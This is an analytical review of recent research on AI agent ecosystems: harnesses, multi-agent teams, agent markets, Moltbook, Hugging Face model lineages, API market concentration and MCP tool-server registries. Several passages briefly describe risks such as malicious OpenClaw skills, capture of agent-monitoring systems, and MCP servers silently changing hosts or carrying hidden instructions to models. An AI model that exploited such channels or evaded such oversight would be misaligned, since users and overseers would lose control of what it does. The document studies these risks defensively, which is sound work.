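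Suppose a careless agent charges $1 a job, and one job in 1,000 causes $500 of damage, an average of 50 cents per job. Checks that prevent the damage add 10 cents to the price. If the buyer would bear the damage, a trustworthy certificate that an agent runs these checks solves the problem, because the buyer will pay an extra 10 cents to avoid an average loss of 50 cents. If a stranger would bear it, the information in the certificate is not enough, because the buyer saves 10 cents by ignoring it. A tax on the harm, legal liability or a minimum standard for every agent could change the buyer's decision.

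*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) comes from the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain system with its own token. Different parts of the system would set the rules for a job, carry it out and check the result. Ruan argues that safety would then be a property of the whole system, and careful agents would no longer be at a disadvantage. This could work among agents that all have to use the system. But the checks still take resources, and agents can avoid them by trading elsewhere. The foundation also has its own interests, as it both writes the rules and issues the token.

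### Who writes the rules

Most of these safeguards would be easier to build into a new market than to add to an existing one. Agents already buy tools through subscriptions, ordinary contracts and x402, and nobody has to pay a deposit. A regulated market with fees, deposits and secret stoppages would have to draw them away from those options. The most careful firms might join for the reputation, while the firms that most need watching might stay out.

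A government could force companies to take part by making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, which Tomašev and colleagues mention as a possibility. They suggest starting with small trials, such as letting agents manage a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. These trials would be worth running because they could show whether deposits and circuit breakers work as intended. But they wouldn't show how to bring in a company that does better under current arrangements, or a country that hopes to attract such companies with looser rules.

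The people who run the register and the monitoring systems would also have a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a network of agents that had become generally intelligent, might capture these systems and switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Capture could also happen through honest advice. The largest AI companies know most about how agents behave, so regulators would naturally consult them, and they could recommend large deposits and expensive safety tests that they can afford but the bookkeeping firm can't.

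## Does capability come from the model or from what is built around it?

If general capability will come from many contributors, their work outside the model should matter a lot and keep mattering as models improve. Better harnesses would let the same model do new things, teams of agents would finish tasks that no member could finish alone, and agents with different owners would find one another and work together. If it will come from a few laboratories, harnesses should mostly compensate for weak models and matter less each year. One strong agent should usually beat a team on the same budget, and open networks of agents should add little.

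Laboratories write harnesses too, including Claude Code and Codex, so a large effect from harnesses wouldn't show that capability comes from many contributors. That also depends on who else can write a good harness and how long its advantage lasts.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) review the research on agents in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* and ask whether the bottleneck is the model, the harness or the connection between them. They argue that performance depends on how the model and harness work together, so it doesn't divide neatly into a share for each. That seems right, but researchers can still hold one fixed and change the other.

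### One model, three harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in each of three harnesses. GAIA is a collection of 466 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The study used 53 of the easier tasks and 86 harder ones, and each model had three attempts at each task in each harness. In the simplest harness, the model alternates between thinking and acting until it has an answer. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

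Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder tasks in the simple harness and 84% in the one with a rater. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

These figures leave out runs that failed because of a bug in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder tasks is only 14 points.

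Some of the gap probably comes from the tools. The simple harness gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Those two harnesses improved Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, so the search tool may have mattered more than the division of labour. But the arrangement of the work still made a large difference for Gemini, which solved 86% of the harder tasks when it planned first and 75% in the harness with a rater, using the same tools in both.

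Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's three models, this was true on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones, where the harness made the most difference to the strongest model. The harness made little difference to GPT-5.5 on either set of tasks, so a result for one company's models may not carry over to another's.

### When a harness stops helping

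*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares mini-SWE-agent, a bare harness that gives the model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product with many built-in functions. The study ran ten open-weight models in both, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek.

In one test, the models had to fix reported problems in existing software. OpenCode's advantage over the bare harness shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode made little difference to the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and had almost no effect on the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without it.

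In the other, more open-ended tests, the models had to write an entire program that behaved like an existing one, or work out how to use somebody else's code for a practical job. Only the stronger models reliably did better with OpenCode on these tasks. Across 200 programs, using OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%.

The two studies mostly agree once we account for task difficulty. A harness helps most when the model could do the task but tends to lose track of what it is doing. It adds little when the model would succeed anyway or is too weak to follow the harness's procedures. Opus could do GAIA's easier tasks in any harness, but needed help with the harder ones. Fixing a reported bug has become fairly routine for strong models, but writing a whole program has not. Hu and colleagues add that laboratories may have trained their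 models specifically to fix bugs.

If this explanation is right, harnesses will stay useful as models improve, but for increasingly hard tasks. A company that sells a harness for fixing bugs will lose its advantage sooner than one that sells a harness for writing whole programs. Laboratories can speed this up by training their next model to do what an outside harness does well. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors by themselves.

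Both experiments ran the models without extended reasoning, which people normally switch on for hard problems. Newer models have also replaced the ones Starace tested. The exact gaps are therefore out of date, but the pattern may still hold.

### Who can write a good harness

Hu and colleagues also added parts to the bare harness one at a time, to see which helped the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models write whole programs. Proper tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. But helpers with general roles, such as designing the architecture, made the results worse. Summarising old messages to save space also made them worse, probably because the summaries left out details the model needed later.

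One task was to recreate jq, a program that processes data files. In the bare harness, the agent ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, learned little about its main functions, and wrote a copy that passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, with all the added parts, it ran the original only 43 times and passed 68%. On another program, the agent in the bare harness explored too little. It ran the original three times, concluded that it understood the program, and passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

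With all its parts, the researchers' harness scored within about two points of Claude Code on both models. Eight people at three universities had reproduced most of the benefit of a commercial product without needing a data centre, which favours the view that many people can contribute. But if eight academics can reproduce a company's harness, a laboratory can also copy one that outsiders build.

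A laboratory's model can even write the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to write one for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The tests measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. For example, a question might ask where a woman will look for her keys if somebody moved them while she was out. The model writing the harness could see 195 sample questions with answers. It wrote a first version, studied the mistakes and revised the harness, usually over about five rounds. The researchers then tested the result on the full set of 3,900 questions.

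GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% on its own, 76% on average over 57 runs with different harnesses, and 91% with the best harness, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness. On these tests, the best harness added 42 points to the smaller model's score, while switching to the larger model added 13.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the harness, since GPT-5.4 would probably have improved with one too. On one test, GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 41% on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. It may often have failed to give a usable answer, and all the harnesses corrected the answer format. On another test, the answer usually depended on whether a character had seen something change. Some of the models wrote ordinary code to apply this rule, and the harnesses written by GPT-5.5 got every question right. Code like that works well on the test but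 wouldn't help much with real people.

The gains were smaller when the model inside the harness was stronger. Five of the models also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76% alone. These harnesses raised its score by 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini, and slightly lowered its scores on two tests where it already did well.

It isn't obvious who deserves credit for such a harness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the best ones, while the one GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself helped much less, bringing it to 68%. So most of the skill came from two laboratories, although anyone can own the harness. The bookkeeping firm could pay for a frontier model once, to write a harness for its invoice reader, and then run the cheap model for years. This would spread the laboratories' capability to more places. The firm would also depend less on the laboratories, but only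 for invoices.

### Why long jobs need checking

A good harness matters more on long jobs because errors accumulate, as in the five-step financial report. On the same assumptions, a ten-step job succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if each step has a 90% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each step has a 99% chance. An improvement that is hard to notice on one step can therefore let an agent finish most of the long jobs it is given, when before it failed at most of them.

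Checking can have a similar effect without a better model. Suppose the harness catches nine out of ten failed steps, never rejects a good one, and lets the agent try each failed step once more. A step then succeeds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981,

and the ten-step job succeeds about 83% of the time. The agent has to do only about 9% more work, plus whatever the checks cost.

If the work is checked only at the end, an agent that has to start again after every failure needs about 29 steps on average to finish the job, even if that check is perfect. With a perfect check after each step, which Lean can provide in mathematics, it needs about 11.

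Most checks are less reliable than that, particularly when the same model does the work and the checking.

### Does a team beat one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results.
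- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

The study covered 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and task type, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and roughly the same computing budget.

The effect of using a team of agents instead of one depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a centralised team 63%, an 81% improvement. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and every kind of team did worse, with independent teams lowest at 17%, a 70% drop. Effects on other tasks were smaller. Debate between agents improved web research by 9%, and every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software.

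The agents' records show why. To make a certain kind of wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check supplies that all of them could already see, and a third craft the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task with three short steps. In financial analysis, several agents could research different sources at the same time. The financial report, which Tomašev and colleagues use as their example of a patchwork, is therefore close to the best case for a team.

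Teams with an orchestrator also contained errors better. By one measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, but the teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a team of agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurts when it succeeds more often. This would weaken the case for patchwork AGI, since single agents would pass that threshold on more tasks as models improved. Teams would still help on harder tasks, but only until better models passed the threshold on those too. The evidence for the rule is fairly weak, though. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the statistical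 effect behind it doesn't hold under a stricter test, and that Kim and colleagues checked the rule with only 20 tasks per combination.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another AI playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked things up and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed technical checks, and about as well in the other. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two of the 13, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91% of the telephone company's problems as a single agent and 11% as a team.

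Part of the reason was a limit on how much text the team could produce, about four times what a single agent normally needed. Many conversations ended because the team reached this limit. But even without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent in the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

The team was also seriously flawed because its orchestrator made plans without seeing the tool descriptions. It sometimes asked for tools that didn't exist, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. When Yang and Shi later showed it the descriptions in a small trial, that share rose to 72%, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

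Still, an open network could easily have this flaw, because a buyer often won't know exactly what a stranger's agent can do. Protocols such as MCP help by letting tool owners publish descriptions of their tools in a standard form. A single agent has less of this problem because it can see everything that has happened so far, whereas members of a team have to condense what they know into messages.

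### Can prices replace an orchestrator?

Hayek's argument suggests that agents might coordinate by buying and selling unfinished work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for each step of a job. The winner buys the work from the previous agent, improves it and sells it to the next. The agent that finishes the job collects the customer's payment.

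Suppose a customer will pay $1 for a correct answer. A writing agent has an 80% chance of getting it right from a set of documents, and the writing costs 10 cents, so the documents are worth up to 70 cents to that agent. If a rival would pay 65 cents, the writing agent has to bid slightly more, and the search agent that found the documents receives the money. A search agent that finds better documents can charge more for them, so it has a reason to look for what the writing agent needs even though no orchestrator tells it to.

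If the writing agent has no rival, it can offer the search agent one cent. The search agent then can't cover its costs and leaves the market, and any agent that used to sell to it loses its buyer. Gemp and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated market for translation. When each step had only one agent, nearly all trade collapsed unless the marketplace paid a subsidy. With two slightly different competitors for each step, the market worked with only some bidding methods. With four, it worked with all of them.

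In a more realistic test, the agents answered questions using four separate collections of documents, including medical journals and news. Two search agents competed to search each collection, and another agent wrote the answer. All ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. The market answered 73% of the questions correctly. One agent working alone answered 48% correctly with the same model and 79% with the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The market cost about a tenth of a cent per question, roughly three times as much as the single Flash-Lite agent and a tenth as much as the single Pro agent.

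This is the best evidence so far that cheap agents can nearly match a better model by trading, but the result depends heavily on how the agents learn to bid and on the task. With another standard way of learning to bid, the market got only 40% right, worse than a single agent. On questions that require facts from two passages, the market did no better than one agent with the same model and cost about eight times as much. On difficult mathematics problems, an auction beat an ordinary orchestrator by 74.8% to 72.6% at a similar cost, so prices can coordinate agents about as well as an orchestrator can.

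The market still had something like a central planner. Before each round of bidding in the document test, another model read the job and scored every agent for relevance, and this scoring accounted for almost half the total cost. One research team designed all the agents and left cheating and collusion for later work, though a real market would have to deal with both. A laboratory could also run an auction among its own agents, so even a very successful auction wouldn't show that the agents need different owners.

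### Strangers' agents on OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026 a large number of agents with different owners met in one place. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source harness that lets an AI agent use its owner's files, command line and web browser. People extend it with "skills" that other users have written, often with nothing to stop a malicious skill from reaching the rest of the computer. An OpenClaw agent can start on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, look for something to do and then stop.

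Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion forum for agents only, opened in the last week of January. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 217 agents that had posted or started a sub-forum before the site's rapid growth began on 30 January. By the end of the next day there were 12,684, and they had written 44,411 posts. Registrations grew even faster, with more than 150,000 agents signing up within three days. The site soon claimed 1.5 million, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) puts the number at over two million.

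Most of these registrations mean very little. Security researchers at Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could register more with a simple program. People could also post as an agent.

The agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion based on crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete, which made news around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of this the agents did without a person telling them to. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. The result is zero for an agent that posts exactly every four hours, but above 1 for an agent with gaps of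 one, one and ten hours, even though the average gap is the same.

Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting by itself, and a result above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 27% appeared to be acting by themselves, 37% appeared to be following human prompts, and 37% were unclear.

Li was able to test the method when Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after the security breach, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37% overall. This fits the idea that people were paying close attention to those agents. The method can still misclassify individual agents. A computer that keeps crashing will make an autonomous agent's timing irregular, and a person can write a message for an agent to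 post on schedule.

Li's conclusion that people were overwhelmingly responsible for the most famous episodes is stronger than the data justify. Of six episodes, three began with an agent whose timing suggested human prompting, one with an agent whose timing was mixed, and two with agents that had posted too little to classify. The data support the weaker claim that none of the six clearly began with an agent acting by itself.

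The agents also had little real conversation. Nearly 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents hardly ever commented on the posts of agents that had commented on theirs. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Jiang and colleagues found that a single agent had published 4,535 almost identical posts less than ten seconds apart.

Manik and Wang (2026) report a slightly more encouraging result in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They found that 18.4% of posts contained instructions, and that other agents were more likely to reply with a warning to these posts than to the rest. However, they identified instructions by looking for words such as "use", "run" and "should", which also appear in ordinary conversation. They had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. They also assumed that agents had written everything themselves, which Li's results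 call into question.

None of this shows agents with different owners dividing up a job and finishing it. Moltbook is a poor test of whether they could, because it rewarded agents for popular posts rather than completed work. The x402 payments are a somewhat better test, since a buyer at least wanted something, but the independent trade there was also small. Both cases show that the number of agents or tools registered on a network is weak evidence about the network itself.

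### How long an outsider's lead lasts

For now, the evidence suggests that general capability comes mainly from the laboratories. A good harness can add as much as a better model on a particular kind of task, and people outside the laboratories can build one. But general capability means doing a wide range of tasks, and no experiment here shows a harness enabling a weak model to do that. Each team of agents that worked well had a single designer. Agents with different owners might also work well together, but hardly anybody has tested them on real jobs with good tools and enough competition.

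The most useful measurement would be how long an outside contribution keeps its value. Suppose a laboratory's model solves 50% of a large set of new, difficult tasks in the laboratory's harness and 65% in an independent company's harness. Six months later, the laboratory's next model solves 65% in the laboratory's harness. If the independent harness no longer improves on that, the company had a six-month lead. If an updated version raises the new model's score to 80%, outsiders are still adding as much as before. Researchers would have to repeat this over several generations of models and in many fields, with new tasks each time so that laboratories couldn't train on them. Comparing strong and weak models at one moment, as Starace and Hu and colleagues did, is a rough substitute.

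Researchers could use the same tasks for the test that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which looks for work that no member of a network could do alone. They should also compare the network with the laboratory's best system, and count only the tasks that neither that system nor any single member can complete on the same total budget, including transaction costs. If that number grew with each generation of models, it would be strong evidence for patchwork AGI. If it stayed near zero even after connecting agents had become cheap and easy, the evidence would favor the laboratories' side.

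## How decentralised are the open-source hubs and API markets?

Even if a few laboratories create most general capability, thousands of other parties can own copies of it, adapt it and sell it. To judge how decentralised this ecosystem is, we need to know both how many contributors there are and how few of them the rest depend on. If a town's two hundred restaurants all buy fish from one wholesaler, for example, none of them can serve fish when the wholesaler's freezer breaks down.

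Public records can be used to measure, at least roughly, the decentralisation of the site where developers share open-weight models, the market for models sold through APIs, and the registries that list tool servers.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million of its models. Developers who upload a modified model can name the model it came from, and the researchers used these declarations to draw family trees. Some modifications are fine-tunes. Others are quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory, or adapters, which add a small set of new parameters. A few developers merge several models into one.

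IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has a family of 147 models. Thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tunes come directly from IBM's original. Only two of those fine-tunes have descendants, yet the family spans five generations. Some other families span nearly 40.

Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which lists details such as licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more in common than models picked at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If people changed models at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have its own changes. So people who have probably never met must tend to make the same changes. Some of this similarity may come from shared software rather than shared aims, since fine-tuning tools seem to write part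 of the documentation automatically.

Licences tend to become looser as models are modified. About 15% of modified models have a different licence from their parent, and most of these changes are from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some sexual uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. The most common replacements are the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such conditions. Modifiers may have no right to make this change, but it seems to be common. If each generation had an independent 15% chance of changing the licence, only about 44% of models five generations down would have kept the original one throughout (0.85⁵). A laboratory that relies on licence terms to control later uses of its model should therefore not expect those terms to last through many generations of modification.

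Documentation gets thinner too. A parent model's card (the page explaining what the model does and how its developer made it) is on average about twice as long as its child's. Around 30% of the modified models' cards contain a phrase saying that software generated the text. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may therefore know little about what the previous four developers did to it.

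Laufer and colleagues studied descriptions of the models and didn't compare their parameters or behaviour, so the findings don't show whether a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, for example, remains after five rounds of modification. The findings also leave out any relationship that a developer didn't declare.

### Who gets the downloads

Most models uploaded to Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. They excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

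Even among the 851,000 models that remained, half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, or about one in 300.

Popular models now come from a wider range of developers, however. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads until late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share for all companies fell from 69% to 37%, while the share for individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together took 14% of the downloads of recent models.

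It isn't obvious who should get the credit for a download. Suppose DeepSeek releases a model that is too big for a laptop, a volunteer uploads a quantised copy, and 100,000 people download it. In the raw figures, those downloads count as the volunteer's, although DeepSeek did nearly all the work that made the model capable. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, LM Studio Community, Comfy and MLX Community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

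Longpre and colleagues had people label the 2,875 most popular models by hand, partly to identify those made from other models. Fine-tuned models received 21% of this group's downloads, models given further pretraining 16%, and quantised copies 4%. Together, these derived models received about two fifths of the downloads. Their current share is probably higher, because quantised models' share of downloads tripled to 12% between 2024 and 2025.

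The site has many independent sources of models, not just a few base-model developers whose work others modify. When Longpre and colleagues credited each modified model to the developer of its base model, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty still rose from about 20% to more than half.

They mostly supply small models, though. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, whereas Kimi K2, a large open-weight model of that year, has a trillion. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on the site was a detector of explicit images, which is useful to anyone who runs a website but can't write a contract or plan a journey. The long tail of developers is therefore good evidence that many people build specialised tools, but much weaker evidence that many people contribute to general capability.

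Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. They overstate it when software downloads an old, otherwise unused model each time its developers run tests, and understate it when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers. Longpre and colleagues reduced the first problem by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation, but they could do little about the second.

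And however many developers there are, they share one site, which NVIDIA has agreed to buy.

### What people buy through OpenRouter

Many businesses pay to use a model through an API instead of downloading one. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single API. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the year to November 2025. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies usually charge by the token.

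Two of the five authors work at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the other three at OpenRouter. They conclude that customers will keep using many different models, which is also the reason to use OpenRouter. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but the sample probably overrepresents customers who like to switch models, because a company that only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic. The records also leave out companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own computers. Including the latter would raise the share of open-weight models, so it is hard to tell which way the overall bias goes.

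Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The share of all tokens handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-weight traffic at the start of the period, but by the end no model had more than about a quarter.

The market was much less diverse in programming, the work that businesses pay most for. Across all models, Anthropic received more than 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period. More than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, and only 15% to 20% went to programming.

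Customers were also willing to pay a lot for a model they preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but still handled more tokens. Newer models have since replaced both, and market shares can change a lot in a year, but the example shows why many cheap alternatives don't necessarily weaken the leading companies.

### From two equal firms to five

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, in per cent:

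H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000. Two equal firms give an index of 50² + 50², or 5,000, and n equal firms give 10,000/n. So dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. Squaring the shares makes large firms count the most, so a hundred tiny newcomers barely change the index.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated the index for companies that sell language models through APIs.

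| First quarter of | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The market thus went from about as concentrated as one with two equal firms to about as concentrated as one with five. Most of this change came from OpenAI, whose share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, reducing its contribution to the index from 4,225 points to 1,156. DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. However, the four largest companies still had 81% of the market in 2026, and the index fell much more slowly in the last year than in the first two.

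These numbers are only approximate, because Du had no data on actual sales and estimated the shares from other evidence.

Aubakirova and colleagues give token counts for the ten largest suppliers of open-weight models on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek supplied 43% of these tokens and Qwen 17%. The same formula gives an index of about 2,370, roughly what four equal firms would produce. Including smaller suppliers would lower the index a little, and the market became more even towards the end of the year. Still, the supply of open-weight models does not seem to have been much less concentrated than the API market as a whole.

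The index also doesn't measure what the sellers depend on. A market split equally among five companies would have an index of 2,000 even if they all rented computers from the same cloud provider, and one failure at that provider could stop them all.

### Cheaper models, but not at the top

New competitors have helped bring prices down. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. By February 2025, Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model. Du estimates that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.5 years for the middle class, though prices for individual models vary widely around both trends.

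Du found no clear price trend for flagship models. This may be partly because models generally counted as flagships if they cost more than $5 per million tokens. A flagship that became cheap enough would join a lower class, so the average price of those that remained couldn't fall very far. But the result also fits companies' tendency to charge a lot for a new ability until somebody else can offer it. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, cost $15 per million input tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a rival, R1, for 55 cents.

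If this pattern continues and ordinary models remain good enough for the job, cheap specialists such as the bookkeeping firm's invoice reader will keep their price advantage for longer.

### The same model from different hosts

Anyone with enough computing power can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so customers can often choose from ten or more hosts for the same model. This looks like the most decentralised part of the market. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hosts sell the same thing.

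In one study, competing hosts of six open-weight models received identical tasks. Their prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. The hosts usually did equally well on easy tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, but could differ a lot on harder ones. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of eleven hosts running Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75%. Some of these tests were small, so chance may account for part of the spread.

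In larger tests, with 100 to 150 questions each, many hosts did about equally well, with some serious exceptions. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well as the others on general-knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A customer who tested only general knowledge would not have noticed the problem.

Hosts can differ because they quantise the model to different degrees, use different software or stop long answers sooner. More expensive hosts usually answered faster, but price had almost no relationship with accuracy. When He and colleagues repeated the measurements after 13 days, the cheapest host that was good enough had changed in four of 17 cases, mostly because a host had become unreliable, recovered or left the market.

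Having many hosts protects customers against a monopoly price, but makes it harder for them to know what they are getting. Meta can test Llama thoroughly before release, yet its results may not hold for the copy a particular customer uses. He and colleagues measured accuracy but did not measure safety. If a host can damage a model's reasoning without anyone announcing it, though, it might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Checking component alignment once, at the laboratory, would then not be enough.

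### Twenty thousand tool servers

The main standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other large AI companies soon adopted. Anyone can write a tool server and list it in a public registry, often with little checking.

Early counts of these servers were badly inflated. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online catalogues. Fewer than half remained after the researchers removed placeholders, inactive copies and projects with no working code. In one catalogue, MCP Market, only 26% of the server entries passed these checks. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) counted 67,057 servers in a partly different set of six registries, including a general store for JavaScript software. These totals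 depend heavily on where researchers look and what they exclude, so comparing them wouldn't show how fast the number of servers is growing.

The official registry gives a clearer idea of growth. Its oldest record dates from September 2025, and Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 servers there in August 2026. Few of them seem to have attracted much attention. The median server had one star on GitHub, where developers can star projects they like, and about 7,000 had none.

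Stars are a poor substitute for usage data, which the registry doesn't have. We therefore can't calculate a Herfindahl index for tool servers or say whether ten of them handle most of the work. Few sellers earn much through x402, which suggests that use is very uneven, but most tool servers don't charge that way.

Kraishan also found that, of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51% had changed their description, their software packages or the internet address they send users to. In 41% of them, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Many of these changes were new descriptions, some of which may only have corrected a spelling mistake.

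Servers that move to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan found 370 of them, about 4% of the servers with several versions. Suppose the bookkeeping firm sells its invoice reader to an unknown company. The travel-expenses agent abroad keeps using the tool under the same name, and its employer's receipts now go to the new owner's computers. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were probably routine, but people who had already installed these servers received no notice through the protocol and couldn't have told a routine move from a hijacking.

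The registry also doesn't record what each server's tools do, so an owner can rewrite a tool completely without leaving a trace there. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, which means a buyer who reviewed a tool before installing it may have reviewed a version that was already out of date.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security problems and checked a sample of the results by hand. After correcting for false alarms, about 7.6% appeared to have a serious weakness, most often because they accepted connections from anyone. The scan found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions for the AI model, although it could have missed disguised ones. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Careless developers may be more likely to produce both, so this doesn't show that the changes caused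 the weaknesses.

Tool servers come from thousands of developers but share a few foundations. Nearly four fifths of the entries in the official registry point to code on GitHub. Guo and colleagues found that servers written in Java overwhelmingly used one set of software libraries, called Spring, so a single flaw in Spring could expose many otherwise unrelated servers. All of the servers also depend on the same protocol.

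### What the open-weight lag means

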